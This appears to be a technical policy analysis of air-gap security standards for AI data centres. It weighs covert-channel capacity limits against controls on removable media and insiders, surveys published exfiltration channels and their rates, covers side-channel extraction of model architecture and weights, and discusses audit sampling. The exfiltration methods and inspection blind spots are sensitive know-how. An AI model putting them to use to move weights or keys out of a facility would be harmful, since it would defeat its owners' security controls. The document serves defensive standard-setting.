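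An error in the sender's assumed power produces a roughly proportional error in the estimated capacity. Suppose inspectors find that a facility meets a 1 kbit/s ceiling over a 1 GHz band, but the sender is 1,000 times more powerful than they assumed. The true capacity is then about 1 Mbit/s. A single device that inspectors failed to find could therefore make the difference between an acceptable leak and a serious one.

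A standard could avoid the guess by naming a reference sender, with a stated power and frequency range, and requiring the facility to hold that sender below the ceiling. Two inspectors would then get comparable results, much as they do with the transmitter in an NSA shielding test. Choosing the reference would still require a judgement about what an attacker could hide, but the standard's drafters would make it once and in public, instead of leaving each developer to pick a convenient figure.

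A ceiling on covert capacity also requires a list of channels. No instrument measures the total, so an owner has to estimate capacity separately for radio waves, sound, power cables and so on, then add up the results. If a facility has 20 routes and each meets a limit of 1 kbit/s, the boundary as a whole might leak 20 kbit/s. MIRI argues that the number of independent physical routes is finite and that a defender can cover them all, but it calls this "a strong claim" and asks readers to look for gaps.

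As with shielding, a list of physical routes is still better than a list of known attacks. But when researchers find an unexpected route, or a faster way to use an old one, a compliant facility may suddenly be in breach without having changed anything. For a company that has just finished an expensive building, that could be worse than an outdated list. The standard would need to specify how long an owner has to respond, and whether the owner may keep running its most valuable models in the meantime.

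## The case for putting connections, removable media and people first

A capacity ceiling guards against covert signals, but nobody has publicly documented an attacker using such a signal to steal data from an air-gapped network. The attackers in the documented cases used USB drives, and most of the insiders carried material out of the building. ESET, a Slovak security company, argues that defenders should block the methods attackers are known to use before theoretical ones. Controls on media and people also help keep covert senders out.

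### Attacks that used removable media

ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. A framework is a set of malicious programs that work together, and these 17 spanned about 15 years. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET found no actual or suspected use of a covert physical channel such as radio or sound, although its definition of air-gap malware would have covered frameworks that used one.

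Most of the frameworks let attackers work remotely. The attackers infected an internet-connected computer, then waited for someone to carry a drive between it and the isolated network. In a few cases, they seem to have had someone on site. About half of the frameworks could only take data out, while the others could also bring commands in.

Later cases follow the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group's attacks on isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and then on a government organisation in an EU country between 2022 and 2024. At the embassy, the malware travelled on USB drives that staff moved between connected and isolated machines. ESET thought it unusual for one group to deploy two separate toolsets for reaching isolated computers in five years.

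The most recent example is Ruby Jumper, a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) attributes it to a state-backed group. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports that the group used removable drives to carry commands into air-gapped networks and stolen data out. The article names no victim organisation, so it is better evidence of the group's capabilities than of what it has stolen.

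Two older breaches had larger consequences. Stuxnet, malware that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly entered on a USB device that a mechanic plugged in. RAND cites a news report that the operation used several front companies just to get the mechanic into the site, and also attacked five suppliers. The attackers didn't need to get any data out to cause the damage, so a cap on outgoing data would not have prevented it.

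Agent.btz infected US Department of Defense systems in 2008 and led to the creation of US Cyber Command. RAND traces it to a USB device that someone found in a car park on a base in the Middle East.

Owners of air-gapped networks keep using removable media because they have few other ways to move data. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, makes this point in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Nevo still thinks an air gap is well worth having, because malware that depends on an occasional USB drive is hard to write and gives the attacker much less control than a continuous connection would.

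### Insiders and accidental connections

Many thefts don't involve malware at all. Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019), in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, studied 83 people whom US authorities arrested after November 1985, and who were convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017, for taking Department of Defense material. Public records showed how 45 of them did it:

| Method | People |
| --- | --- |
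| Carried it out in a container, usually a briefcase or gym bag | 17 |
| Hid it on their body or in their clothes | 7 |
| Sent it by email or fax | 10 |
| Memorised it | 10 |
| Misused a courier card | 4 |

The numbers add up to more than 45 because some people used more than one method.

One thief, Brian Regan, took more than 20,000 pages in a gym bag. The government later accused a contractor, Harold Martin III, of taking 50 terabytes over two decades, as much data as 50 copies of a 1 TB model, and keeping the material in his home, car and shed.

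In 1985, a government commission recommended making all bags subject to search at defence sites. The Department of Defense never adopted the idea, presumably because it was impractical. More than 25,000 people pass through the Pentagon each day, but an AI data hall has far fewer visitors, so its owner could search everyone much more easily.

Staff can also connect an isolated network to the outside by mistake. Many classified US networks run automated tests to catch this, and one expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. RAND doesn't specify whether this figure is per network or a total, or whether any secrets got out.

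An attacker could wait for one of these failures or try to cause one. RAND suggests that an attacker might disrupt an important service in the hope that staff would connect outside equipment in their hurry to fix it.

### What the standard would require

A standard based on these incidents would consist mostly of rules about doors, devices and staff. RAND's security levels already contain many of them:

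| Subject | RAND's measures |
| --- | --- |
| Removable media | Remove or block USB ports (SL4); several people approve each transfer out of the isolated network (SL5) |
| Personal devices | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected area (SL4) |
| Physical access | Nobody can enter alone or in a pair without further approval (SL4); nobody works on the system alone (SL5) |
| Vetting | Background checks for all staff, and extensive screening every six months for those with sensitive access (SL3); a reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel (SL4) |
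| Records | Paper and digital logs of every entry, and network monitoring logs that hardware protects from editing (SL4) |
| Inspection | Monthly sweeps for unauthorised devices (SL3); frequent checks of every machine, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables (SL5) |

ESET (2021) also recommends cleaning every drive before it enters the isolated network and preventing programs from running directly from removable drives. It suggests keeping email off the connected computers, since attackers often get in through email.

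The standard's media rule should cover anything that staff can plug in, including chargers and keyboards. RAND found that anyone can buy a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Nevo had seen no reports of its use in an attack, but a rule that covered only storage devices would allow the cable.

A rule about connections should also cover more than the main network. At SL4, RAND wants the developer to be able to match every communication across the boundary to one of a small set of well-understood uses, and to investigate anything else. For an air-gapped network, the list of permitted outside connections would be empty, so any outside connection would be a breach. The developer would still need to record maintenance visits, temporary cables and equipment that arrives for repair, because accidental connections are most likely then.

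### How far vetting can go

Checks before hiring would miss most of the thieves in the Defense Department study. Jaros and colleagues found no evidence that 74 of the 83 had taken their jobs in order to steal. Most became disloyal later, and for 20 of them a setback at work, such as a demotion, contributed to the decision. In 32 cases someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. Continued attention to staff may therefore be more useful than a stricter interview.

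Even very good vetting leaves a considerable risk when many people have access. Nevo imagines a company with 50 employees who can each read the weights, and whom the chief executive is 98 per cent sure wouldn't steal them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one steals the weights is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

To reduce this to about 5 per cent, the company would have to be 99.9 per cent sure of each person. No vetting programme is likely to justify that much confidence.

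Requiring two people for every transfer helps more. With the same 50 employees, the chance that at least two are willing to steal is about 26 per cent, and they would still have to find each other and agree to cooperate. This calculation assumes that employees turn disloyal independently, but a foreign intelligence service that recruits one member of a team may look for a second.

None of these rules stops people from memorizing information, as ten of the thieves in the Defense Department study did. To protect research ideas, the standard would also need the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend.

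Procedures can also fail without anyone noticing. A guard may stop searching colleagues after a few quiet months, or two people may sign for a transfer that only one of them watched. A shielded wall needs maintenance, but it doesn't depend on someone making the same effort every day.

### Attacks that nobody has detected

The biggest weakness in the argument is that it relies on discovered attacks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that counting only detected operations underestimates how common and feasible the advanced methods are.

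ESET acknowledges part of this problem. It finds new malware mainly through reports its security products send from customers' computers, and air-gapped computers don't send any. Several of the 17 frameworks had operated for years before anyone exposed them. ESET's report on the Belarus embassy came five years after the first attack it found there.

Even without this bias, 17 frameworks are too few to rule out other methods. If they were a random sample of all air-gap malware, and 16 per cent of that malware used something other than USB drives, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that all 17 used USB drives.

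The sample is also unlikely to be random. Malware that travels by USB drive often has to pass through an internet-connected computer, where security software may catch it, while a program that sent data out by radio might leave no trace on any connected machine. In addition, all 17 frameworks targeted Windows, but AI clusters mostly run Linux, so the study provides little direct evidence about attacks on Linux systems.

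Detection bias doesn't fully explain one piece of evidence. ESET knew of three of the frameworks only from Vault 7, a collection of leaked internal documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017 and attributed to the CIA. ESET had never found a copy of the malware itself, yet these three frameworks used USB drives like the rest. Three frameworks from one leak can't settle the matter, but they suggest that at least one very capable agency also found drives useful.

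### How states have used emanations

ESET's study notes at the end that none of the frameworks used a channel that would take TEMPEST restrictions to stop. This is a reasonable conclusion about malware, but TEMPEST deals mainly with accidental emanations, which an attacker can pick up without any malware. A study of malware would miss such attacks even if they were common.

Governments have long listened in this way. The US knew about compromising emanations by the Second World War, but according to RAND the first unclassified paper on them did not appear until 1985. For about four decades, states could exploit a weakness that most computer owners had never heard of.

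RAND cites several examples of spying through emanations. The CIA analysed the emanations of an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. A 1988 US Navy security manual said that foreign governments were continually attacking American secure communications and computing facilities solely to exploit emanations. RAND also cites a book that describes industrial spies using the technique.

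By 1947, the Soviet Union was using a related method, an infrared beam that could pick up conversations from up to 1,600 feet (about 490 metres) away. This forerunner of the laser microphone captured speech rather than signals from equipment, but it also worked without anyone entering the room.

These cases show that states will use physical signals when the target is worth the effort. They are weaker evidence about covert channels, because none of them involved malicious software deliberately sending data out. They also mostly concern older equipment, and a cipher machine is much simpler than a hall full of AI accelerators working on many tasks at once. Experiments are needed to determine whether a listener could extract a useful secret from such a hall.

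The history does show that a standard that covered only media, people and network connections would have a serious gap. A developer could search every bag, vet every employee and disable every port, and still leave a cryptographic key exposed to someone in the next building.

### What happens when the easy route closes

Attackers may have relied on USB drives because drives worked. An intelligence service has little reason to develop a difficult radio channel, or to risk revealing one it already has, while staff are carrying drives across the gap. We therefore can't infer from the absence of covert channels in the public record what attackers would do against a developer that had banned removable media.

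Attackers who can't use removable media might next bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery, which could well be easier than using covert channels. The people behind Stuxnet reportedly attacked suppliers as well as the site itself. Attackers would probably target suppliers and repair staff first if a standard controlled media but neglected those groups.

The cost of an attack is harder to judge when the attacker is one of the most capable states. RAND points out that these states build tools and reuse them, so an additional attack may cost them far less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. They could already have a method that a company's security team considers far too expensive to develop.

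Strict control of connections, removable media and people would remove most of the practical ways to steal a large model, because any remaining covert channels would probably be too slow to carry it. It would give much less protection to small secrets such as an encryption key or a research idea.

ESET's advice to start with known methods is still sensible for a developer with a limited budget, because blocking ports and searching bags is cheap compared with shielding a building. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that countermeasures against emanations were very costly and that nobody knew the Defense Department's total spending on them. It called for better evaluations of which countermeasures were needed.

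But a developer can't always follow that order. It can ban phones and disable USB ports within weeks, whereas it has to decide on shielding before construction, probably without a public case of a covert channel to guide it.

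## What covert-channel experiments show, and whether it carries over to AI data centres

There is no recorded theft by covert channel, so a developer deciding whether to pay for shielding has to rely on laboratory experiments. These show that malicious software can send information out of an isolated computer in many ways, mostly at rates better suited to stealing a password or key than a model. But nearly all the experiments used desktop PCs, laptops or phones, and research on AI chips has mostly studied side channels.

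### Published rates and distances

Carrara and Adams's *Out-of-Band Covert Channels* (2016) is an early survey of the field. Carrara's doctoral thesis, *Air-Gap Covert Channels* (2016), sorts the channels by medium: sound, light, vibration, magnetism, heat and radio. Carrara found them slower than ordinary radio links but fast enough for text, recorded audio and encryption keys. In experiments with unmodified laptops, desktops and phones, sound carried hundreds of bits per second without people nearby noticing, and thousands when nobody was nearby.

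*A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) compares channels by how long each takes to send 256 bits. Most of the radio, light and sound channels it lists take from under a second to a few minutes. Fan noise takes 17 to 33 minutes, and heat takes 32 to 256 hours.

Two experiments from Ben-Gurion University in Israel show how widely covert-channel speeds vary. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) tested radio signals from three desktop PCs. At 1,000 bits per second, a receiver 3 metres away got 2 to 4 per cent of the bits wrong. At about a tenth of that speed, the signals reached 7 metres without errors. In *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015), heat passing between office PCs up to 40 cm apart carried 1 to 8 bits per hour.

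The same laboratory produced *ODINI* (2018) and *MAGNETO* (2018), which tested magnetic signals through shielding, and *PowerHammer* (2018), which tested signals sent over power lines. The table gives leading results for each medium. The defences come mainly from RAND and MIRI.

| Medium | Published rate | Distance | Defence | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electromagnetic | 300,000 bits per second | Point-blank range | Metal enclosure with protected openings; jamming | BitJabber, reported by MIRI |
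| Electromagnetic | 1,000 bits per second; about 100 | 3 m; 7 m | Same | Guri, *RAMBO* |
| Magnetic, through shielding | 40 bits per second; 5 | 1.5 m; 12.5 cm | Distance; no phones or other devices nearby | *ODINI*; *MAGNETO* |
| Acoustic, from speakers | 20 bits per second | 19 m | No speakers or microphones; metal enclosure | Hanspach, reported in *PowerHammer* |
| Acoustic, from fans | 900 bits per hour | Up to 8 m | Metal enclosure; no phones nearby | Park and colleagues |
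| Optical | About 20 bits per second | Over 30 m | No windows or cameras | Park and colleagues |
| Thermal | 1 to 8 bits per hour | Up to 40 cm | No untrusted machines in the same room | Guri, *BitWhisper* |
| Power line | 10 to 1,000 bits per second | Length of the wiring | Filters; jamming; locked electrical rooms | Park and colleagues; MIRI |

A standard's drafters should check such figures before copying them from a survey. Park and colleagues, for example, give one radio channel a range of 1 to 1.5 metres with a smartphone but only 30 cm with a dedicated receiver, which looks like a misprint.

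The figures also describe unmodified computers, and hidden hardware could do much better. Engineers with purpose-built ultrasonic equipment have sent 180,000 bits per second through 6 metres of air, according to MIRI. The main protection against hidden hardware is to inspect equipment before it enters the building.

### The fastest result from ordinary hardware

In 2020, Zhan and colleagues published BitJabber, the fastest electromagnetic channel from stock hardware that MIRI's author knew of. It sent 300,000 bits per second from a PC's memory at very close range, with under 1 per cent of the bits wrong. Through 15 cm of concrete, it sent 100,000 bits per second.

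This result weakens the usual assumption that covert channels are too slow to carry a model. A rate of 300,000 bits per second is about 24 times the rate that a 5 per cent output cap allows for a 1 TB model. Running continuously, the channel could copy a model with an effective size of 100 GB in a month, or the full terabyte in about ten months. Through the concrete wall, the smaller model would take three months and the full terabyte two and a half years.

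It is much less clear that a sender could keep this up for a month on a busy server, with a receiver close by, without anyone noticing. The signal also weakened quickly with distance, reaching about 3 metres from a PC in a standard metal case and over 8 metres from one with a glass panel. Zhan and colleagues tested DDR3 memory, an older type that AI servers no longer use.

A concrete wall is no substitute for metal. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) also reports an electromagnetic channel that passes through thick concrete, with a longer range than earlier channels. By MIRI's figures, one millimetre of mild steel should weaken BitJabber's signal by more than 1,000 dB. Any leakage from a well-built steel enclosure would therefore come through its doors, seams and openings, including the openings that supply the large amounts of power and cooling an AI rack needs.

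### Signals through shielding

*ODINI* reports 40 bits per second at 1.5 metres from a computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure designed to block radio waves. *MAGNETO* reports 5 bits per second at 12.5 cm through a Faraday bag. A 256-bit key would take about 6 seconds to leak at the faster rate and 51 seconds at the slower one. A 1 TB model would take more than 6,000 years even at the faster rate.

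These results rest on well-established physics. Slowly changing magnetic fields can pass through metal that stops radio waves. MIRI cites separate measurements by Guo and Sun, which found that these fields penetrated a centimetre of copper at the lowest frequencies but had disappeared by 100 kilohertz. The low frequency also keeps these channels slow, so MIRI's design doesn't try to block them, although they could still carry a key.

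The NSA's shielding test starts at 1 kilohertz, so a rack could get its 100 dB rating without anyone measuring how well it blocks fields below that frequency. Neither experiment shows how much would escape from a rack built to the NSA specification, because "Faraday cage" isn't a grade of shielding. A standard that relies on shielded racks to protect keys needs a separate rule for low-frequency magnetic fields. The published ranges are short, so guarding a strip of a few metres around the racks might be cheaper than using thicker metal.

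### What the experiments take for granted

All these experiments start with malicious code already running on the isolated machine. Park and colleagues also assume that nothing interferes with the signal on its way to the receiver. They expect real attacks to run considerably slower than the published rates, because the sender has to avoid attention and the receiver needs a suitable position. Sending the data could take from a few minutes to several days.

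The receiver has to be close, usually within a few metres. In several experiments it was a smartphone, which a developer can ban from the building. The ban should cover more than phones, since *SmartAttack* (2025) used a smartwatch.

Some methods depend on specific hardware. One uses the noise of a mechanical hard drive, so it doesn't work on machines with solid-state drives. Others need a keyboard, a monitor or a speaker. Many also use the processor or memory heavily, and Park and colleagues point out that an administrator might notice the machine slowing down.

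Restricting what software may do is a less certain defence. In *BitWhisper*, a program could still act as the sender from inside a virtual machine, a software-created computer with no direct control of the hardware. The SL5 draft's confined environments for AI-written code may stop that code from reaching secrets, but they don't guarantee that it can't send signals.

### How much other groups have confirmed

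Mordechai Guri is an author of 25 of the last 30 works in Park and colleagues' reference list. Judging by their titles, none of the other five repeats one of his experiments. Park and colleagues planned to recreate every attack in their survey to establish practical speeds and distances, but had not yet done so in 2023.

Among covert channels, sound has the broadest experimental support. Besides Carrara's work in Ottawa, Hanspach's 2013 experiment linked laptops 19 metres apart, and Deshotels later reached 30 metres with smartphones. Wong's thesis *Pontage du réseau séparé* (2018), from the Royal Military College of Canada, also investigated ultrasonic channels. These groups used different equipment, so they didn't strictly replicate one another, but their results together leave little doubt that sound can carry data across an air gap. Sound is also one of the easier channels to restrict,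 since secure sites can remove speakers and microphones, although fan noise would remain.

BitJabber and *RAMBO* give independent evidence that a computer's memory can act as a radio transmitter. Their top transmission rates differ by a factor of 300, so they are much weaker evidence of how fast such a channel would be on another machine.

The magnetic results have the weakest confirmation. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) lists several other magnetic channels and describes their bit rates as usually limited. *ODINI* and *MAGNETO* both come from Guri's laboratory, and Park and colleagues cite no independent repetition of either. Guo and Sun's copper measurements make it plausible that a signal gets through, but they don't confirm the rate or the distance. These results challenge a shielding standard most directly, so repeating them on a properly rated enclosure would be cheap and useful.

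Researchers also keep finding new channels. *SPECTER* (October 2026) describes one that uses the power supplied to USB ports. A rule to block USB data may not cover it, but removing or disabling the ports, as RAND recommends at SL4, would probably stop it.

### Differences in an AI data centre

The experiments apply most directly to offices connected to the isolated network, where the SL5 draft requires shielded rooms but not shielded racks. The computers in these offices may well be ordinary workstations with screens and keyboards, much like those in the experiments. People also use them to read and write about research ideas, which a slow covert channel can carry.

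Thousands of machines run at once in a data hall, and their combined noise could drown out a covert signal. In *RAMBO*, the signal was 38 dB stronger than the noise at half a metre but only 8 dB stronger at 7 metres. If the background noise in a hall were 30 dB higher than in that test, the signal would be only 8 dB stronger than the noise even at half a metre. Nobody seems to have published measurements of the noise in an AI hall at the relevant frequencies.

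Noise can't be assumed to help, though. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded a computer's emissions with a busy Wi-Fi router nearby. With the router a metre from the computer, their accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points. At two metres, it made almost no difference because their software filtered out the interference.

In a large training run, the accelerators work in step, and their power use rises and falls together. A crowded hall might therefore hide one machine's signal while making the power pattern of the whole run easier to see. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) takes its model of this pattern from research on the stability of electricity grids.

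Heat is probably a minor concern in the hall. Servers in a rack are close enough for heat to pass between them, but if they are all on the same isolated network, no data crosses the air gap. The risk arises only where an isolated machine stands next to a connected one, which RAND's rule against untrusted devices in the same room should prevent.

### Power and cooling lines

Every hall needs thick power cables and cooling pipes, which pass through any shielding around it. According to Park and colleagues, an attacker needs physical access to the wiring to listen on a power line. A developer can make that access difficult by keeping electrical rooms inside the guarded perimeter.

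Filters are the standard defence, but MIRI reports that even commercial TEMPEST-grade models typically let through some signals in the kilohertz range. It calculates that each filtered cable could still, in theory, carry 10,000 to 67,000 bits per second. The 64 cables serving a group of eight racks could together carry 640,000 to 4.3 million. These are upper limits for ideal equipment, far above the 1,000 bits per second that Guri's group achieved with software alone. MIRI suggests adding jamming, which it expects to cut the capacity to tens of bits per second per cable. Even at 10 bits per second per cable, 64 cables could leak a 256-bit key in less than half a second.

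Cooling has received much less attention. *HVACKer* (Mirsky, Guri and Elovici, 2017) showed that someone who controls a building's air conditioning can send commands to malicious software on isolated computers by changing the temperature. This channel carries data in, so a limit on outgoing data would not stop it. A developer needs to protect the cooling controls as carefully as a network connection, yet NIST's draft on AI data centres leaves cooling systems to a separate initiative.

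AI racks increasingly use liquid cooling, and there is even less evidence about covert channels through the coolant. MIRI found few strong studies of sound travelling along water-filled pipes. Its figure for electrical signals in the coolant is a rough calculation that nobody has checked by experiment. Nor has anyone tested its proposed remedies, such as grounding the pipes and letting the water fall through an open tank, in an AI data centre.

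### Measurements on AI chips

Research on AI hardware has made rapid progress since 2025, but on side channels, which need no malicious code.

Xiao and colleagues reconstructed the architecture of neural networks, meaning the number, types and settings of their layers, from the radio emissions of five consumer graphics cards. Across all their tests they identified layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and settings with 94 per cent. In tests on one card, accuracy was above 80 per cent at 5 metres, but layer identification fell to 42 per cent at 7 metres. A concrete wall reduced accuracy on settings only slightly, from 88.4 to 85.7 per cent.

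Architecture is the kind of research idea that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want developers to protect, so the result strengthens their case for shielding. But it still falls short of demonstrating an attack on a frontier developer. The method worked best when the attackers had trained it on the same type of card as the target's. On a different generation, average accuracy in identifying layers dropped to 70.5 per cent. Xiao and colleagues showed that the emissions of large language models have visible structure, but they left models spread over several chips to future work, and frontier models run on many chips.

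Stealing weights this way is much harder. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extracted weights from a small network on a small Nvidia module, but with a probe right next to the chip. They then recorded a high-end consumer card from a metre away, through glass, while it ran a language model with a billion weights. With 2 million recordings, they could narrow down one weight in a group of eight, assuming they already knew the other seven. They say the attack is not yet practical at this distance and that metal shielding would stop the leak.

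However, an attacker may not need every weight. Horvath and colleagues point out that companies often adapt a public model by changing a small subset of its weights, and an attacker would then need only that subset. This matters less for a frontier developer that trains its own models from scratch.

Other recent work also emphasises small systems. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes BarraCUDA, an earlier attack that recovered weights from Nvidia chips through their electromagnetic emissions. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) covers the theft of prompts and answers from language models on edge devices, which operate outside data centres.

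Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made the public measurement closest to data-centre conditions, reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, a chip made for data centres, and recorded its power use in five-second samples. They distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, using 930 samples that covered 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work.

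Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training in four ways, each of which slowed it by roughly 30 to 70 per cent. A detector that had never seen the disguise it was tested on still caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, rising to at least 98 per cent after they added a rule aimed at that disguise.

Knowing that a chip is training a model would be of little value to a spy, and the probe has to be inside the server room. But the pattern that reveals training lay mostly below 20 kilohertz, partly in the range that MIRI says commercial power filters can let through. A developer that wants to hide its training schedule from outsiders should therefore check how its filters perform at low frequencies.

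### Gaps in the public evidence

Researchers have measured the power use of AI systems at larger scales, though mainly for energy planning. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which power measurements, at levels from single chips to whole racks or rows, showed the phases of a language model's work. Measurements of entire facilities are hard to find, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* generated artificial data for lack of real ones.

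Public research doesn't appear to include measurements of:

- a covert channel from a working AI rack to a receiver outside the hall;
- the strength of an AI data centre's emanations beyond its walls, compared with the background noise there;
- how much a slow magnetic signal weakens on its way out of a rack rated at 100 dB;
- signals leaving an AI hall through its coolant;
- the recovery of an encryption key from a current AI accelerator at a distance.

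Governments may have made some of these measurements, but they classify much of their work on emanations. Developers could make most of the measurements on their own equipment.

Until someone does, the desktop results indicate roughly how much protection a data hall would need to provide. To meet the limit of about 0.003 bits per second for a 256-bit key replaced daily, the hall would have to slow *ODINI*'s channel by a factor of about 13,000 and *RAMBO*'s by more than 300,000. Noise, distance and metal might achieve this together, but a developer can't count on noise alone. Heat is the only channel in the table that is already slow enough.

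Most of the published channels would be too slow to steal model weights, even if they worked as well in a data hall as on a desk. BitJabber is the exception. The case for shielding racks to protect weights from covert channels in unmodified hardware depends largely on whether anyone can reproduce BitJabber's speed on a modern AI server.

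## What an audit of an air gap can test

Laboratory experiments show which leaks are possible, but only a test of the actual building and equipment can show whether a developer has stopped them. If nobody can test a requirement, outsiders have to take the developer's word that it complies. Tests range from measuring a wall to hiring experts to try to break in. Most of them give stronger evidence when a facility fails than when it passes.

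### Measuring a shield

Shielding is one of the easiest parts of an air gap to test because the result is a number. The NSA test measures how much of a known signal gets through an enclosure, at certain frequencies and locations, on the day of the test. The contractor is responsible for the test and may use its own laboratory, but it must submit the test locations for approval beforehand, and a government representative supervises the test.

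The test uses nine frequencies, and the highest is ten million times the lowest. It could miss a leak that is serious only at frequencies between those tested, although the government can demand extra readings. The instruments also limit how much attenuation the test can confirm. For 100 dB, the receiver has to pick up one ten-billionth of the signal's power. If it loses the signal at 80 dB, the tester knows only that the wall provides at least 80 dB. A US Navy test method, NAVSEA (2005), therefore includes a check that the instruments have enough range.

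Testers can also use a general engineering standard, IEEE's *Method for Measuring the Effectiveness of Electromagnetic Shielding Enclosures* (2006). It normally covers 9 kilohertz to 18 gigahertz, but testers can extend it down to 50 hertz. The extended test would cover much of the range below 1 kilohertz, where slow magnetic signals can pass through metal. The NSA test leaves that range out. The owner chooses the frequencies and the pass mark, so a pass means little without the readings. For example, an owner who set the mark at 20 dB could pass with a wall that lets through a hundredth of the signal's power.

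An audit needs to measure shielding as well as check that builders followed the plans. According to In Compliance Magazine, the foil-lined walls in the SCIF construction rules will not reach the NSA's attenuation levels, which require shielding on all six sides and better doors and filters. An inspector could confirm that all the foil was in place and still know very little about how much signal escapes. The SL5 draft gives an attenuation figure for racks but none for the walls of Red Zones, so an auditor could measure those walls but would have no number to compare the result with.

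### Searching for hidden devices

A sweep is a search for equipment that shouldn't be there, such as a phone, a microphone or a radio transmitter. It can find a device that someone left behind a rack, but it will probably miss one inside an approved server. It also can't detect malicious software that uses the server's own parts to send signals, as in *RAMBO* and BitJabber, because there is no extra device to find.

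Auditors can look for tampering by comparing equipment with a known-good reference. RAND applies this method to software at SL3 and above. The developer keeps a protected master copy, or "gold image", of all software that affects the security of the weights, and frequently compares it with the copies in use. A mismatch may be due to a breach or a mistake, and RAND wants the developer to correct both.

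For hardware, the reference can be an X-ray of a genuine part. MIRI notes that electronics buyers already use such comparisons to catch counterfeits. Thiergart and colleagues list X-rays as one way to inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, though they don't say how often. A comparison can reveal an added or altered component only if the reference is clean. If someone tampered with the design before manufacture, every unit will match the reference. MIRI also expects standard server parts to be easier to check than the building, which has no identical copy for comparison.

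More thorough inspections are more disruptive. Opening a server takes it out of service, but can reveal an undeclared hard drive. Taking parts away and dismantling them gives inspectors almost unlimited time to search, but may destroy the parts.

The SL5 draft also requires developers to test a sample of AI accelerators before accepting them. The test should confirm that the chip keeps the server out of its protected memory, can prove its identity and rejects unsigned code. A chip that passes has working security features, but it could still contain a hidden transmitter.

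Inspecting every device weekly, as RAND calls for at SL5, would be a very large job in a data hall. If a facility had 10,000 devices and each inspection took 15 minutes, the work would take 2,500 hours a week. That would require about 63 full-time inspectors, or 125 if they worked in pairs to follow RAND's rule against anyone being alone with the system.

### How many machines to inspect

Inspecting a random sample is cheaper. MIRI gives the formula for the chance of finding at least one flawed unit:

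P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of units with the flaw and n is the number inspected. Each inspection has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a sound unit, so (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that all of them do. If 5 per cent of the servers in a large hall are flawed, 59 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

If 1 per cent are flawed, the auditor needs 299 inspections.

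The formula assumes that an inspection always recognises the flaw, which is optimistic for a device that a state intelligence service has hidden. If inspectors recognise it only a fraction d of the time, p × d replaces p:

| Share of units flawed | Inspections needed if inspectors always recognise the flaw | Inspections needed if they recognise it half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
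| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If inspectors can't recognise the flaw, no sample is large enough. An auditor could estimate d by planting dummy devices and counting how many the inspectors find, but the result would apply only to flaws about as hard to find as the dummies.

The sample also has to be random. If the developer chooses the servers, or an attacker can learn the choice in advance, the formula no longer applies.

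Sampling is much better at detecting threats that involve many machines than threats that involve only a few. MIRI wants to catch a facility owner who is secretly training a model, which would probably involve many machines, but a spy who wants an encryption key may need to compromise only one. If one of a facility's 10,000 servers contains a hidden transmitter, a random sample of 299 servers has only a 3 per cent chance of including it. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the auditor would have to inspect 9,500 servers.

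The most thorough inspections destroy the hardware, so cost limits how many racks can be inspected this way. At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million a rack, destroying 59 racks would cost $236 million, and destroying 299 about $1.2 billion. MIRI suggests concentrating on components that are cheap to replace and good places to hide something. That makes a larger sample affordable, but it relies on inspectors guessing correctly where to look.

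### Testing output limits

An auditor can test an output cap by trying to send more data than the cap allows and measuring how much gets through. If the limit is physical, such as a cable that can't carry data any faster, the result holds no matter what software an attacker controls. If the limit depends on a setting, the auditor also needs evidence that nobody inside can change it.

At SL5, RAND asks for formal verification of the most important hardware, which means proving mathematically that a design does what it should. This can rule out some design mistakes that a speed test would miss. But the proof covers only the design, so the auditor still has to check that the installed device matches the design.

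None of these tests would detect a second cable that the developer forgot to mention. They also can't show whether the cap is low enough. Removable media are harder to check than cables because the auditor has to rely on transfer records, and a thief won't record the transfer.

### Trying to get a message out

RAND's SL4 requires the developer to test continuously whether the network is isolated. The developer places harmless software inside the protected setup, where it tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. RAND says some people call this blue-dye testing.

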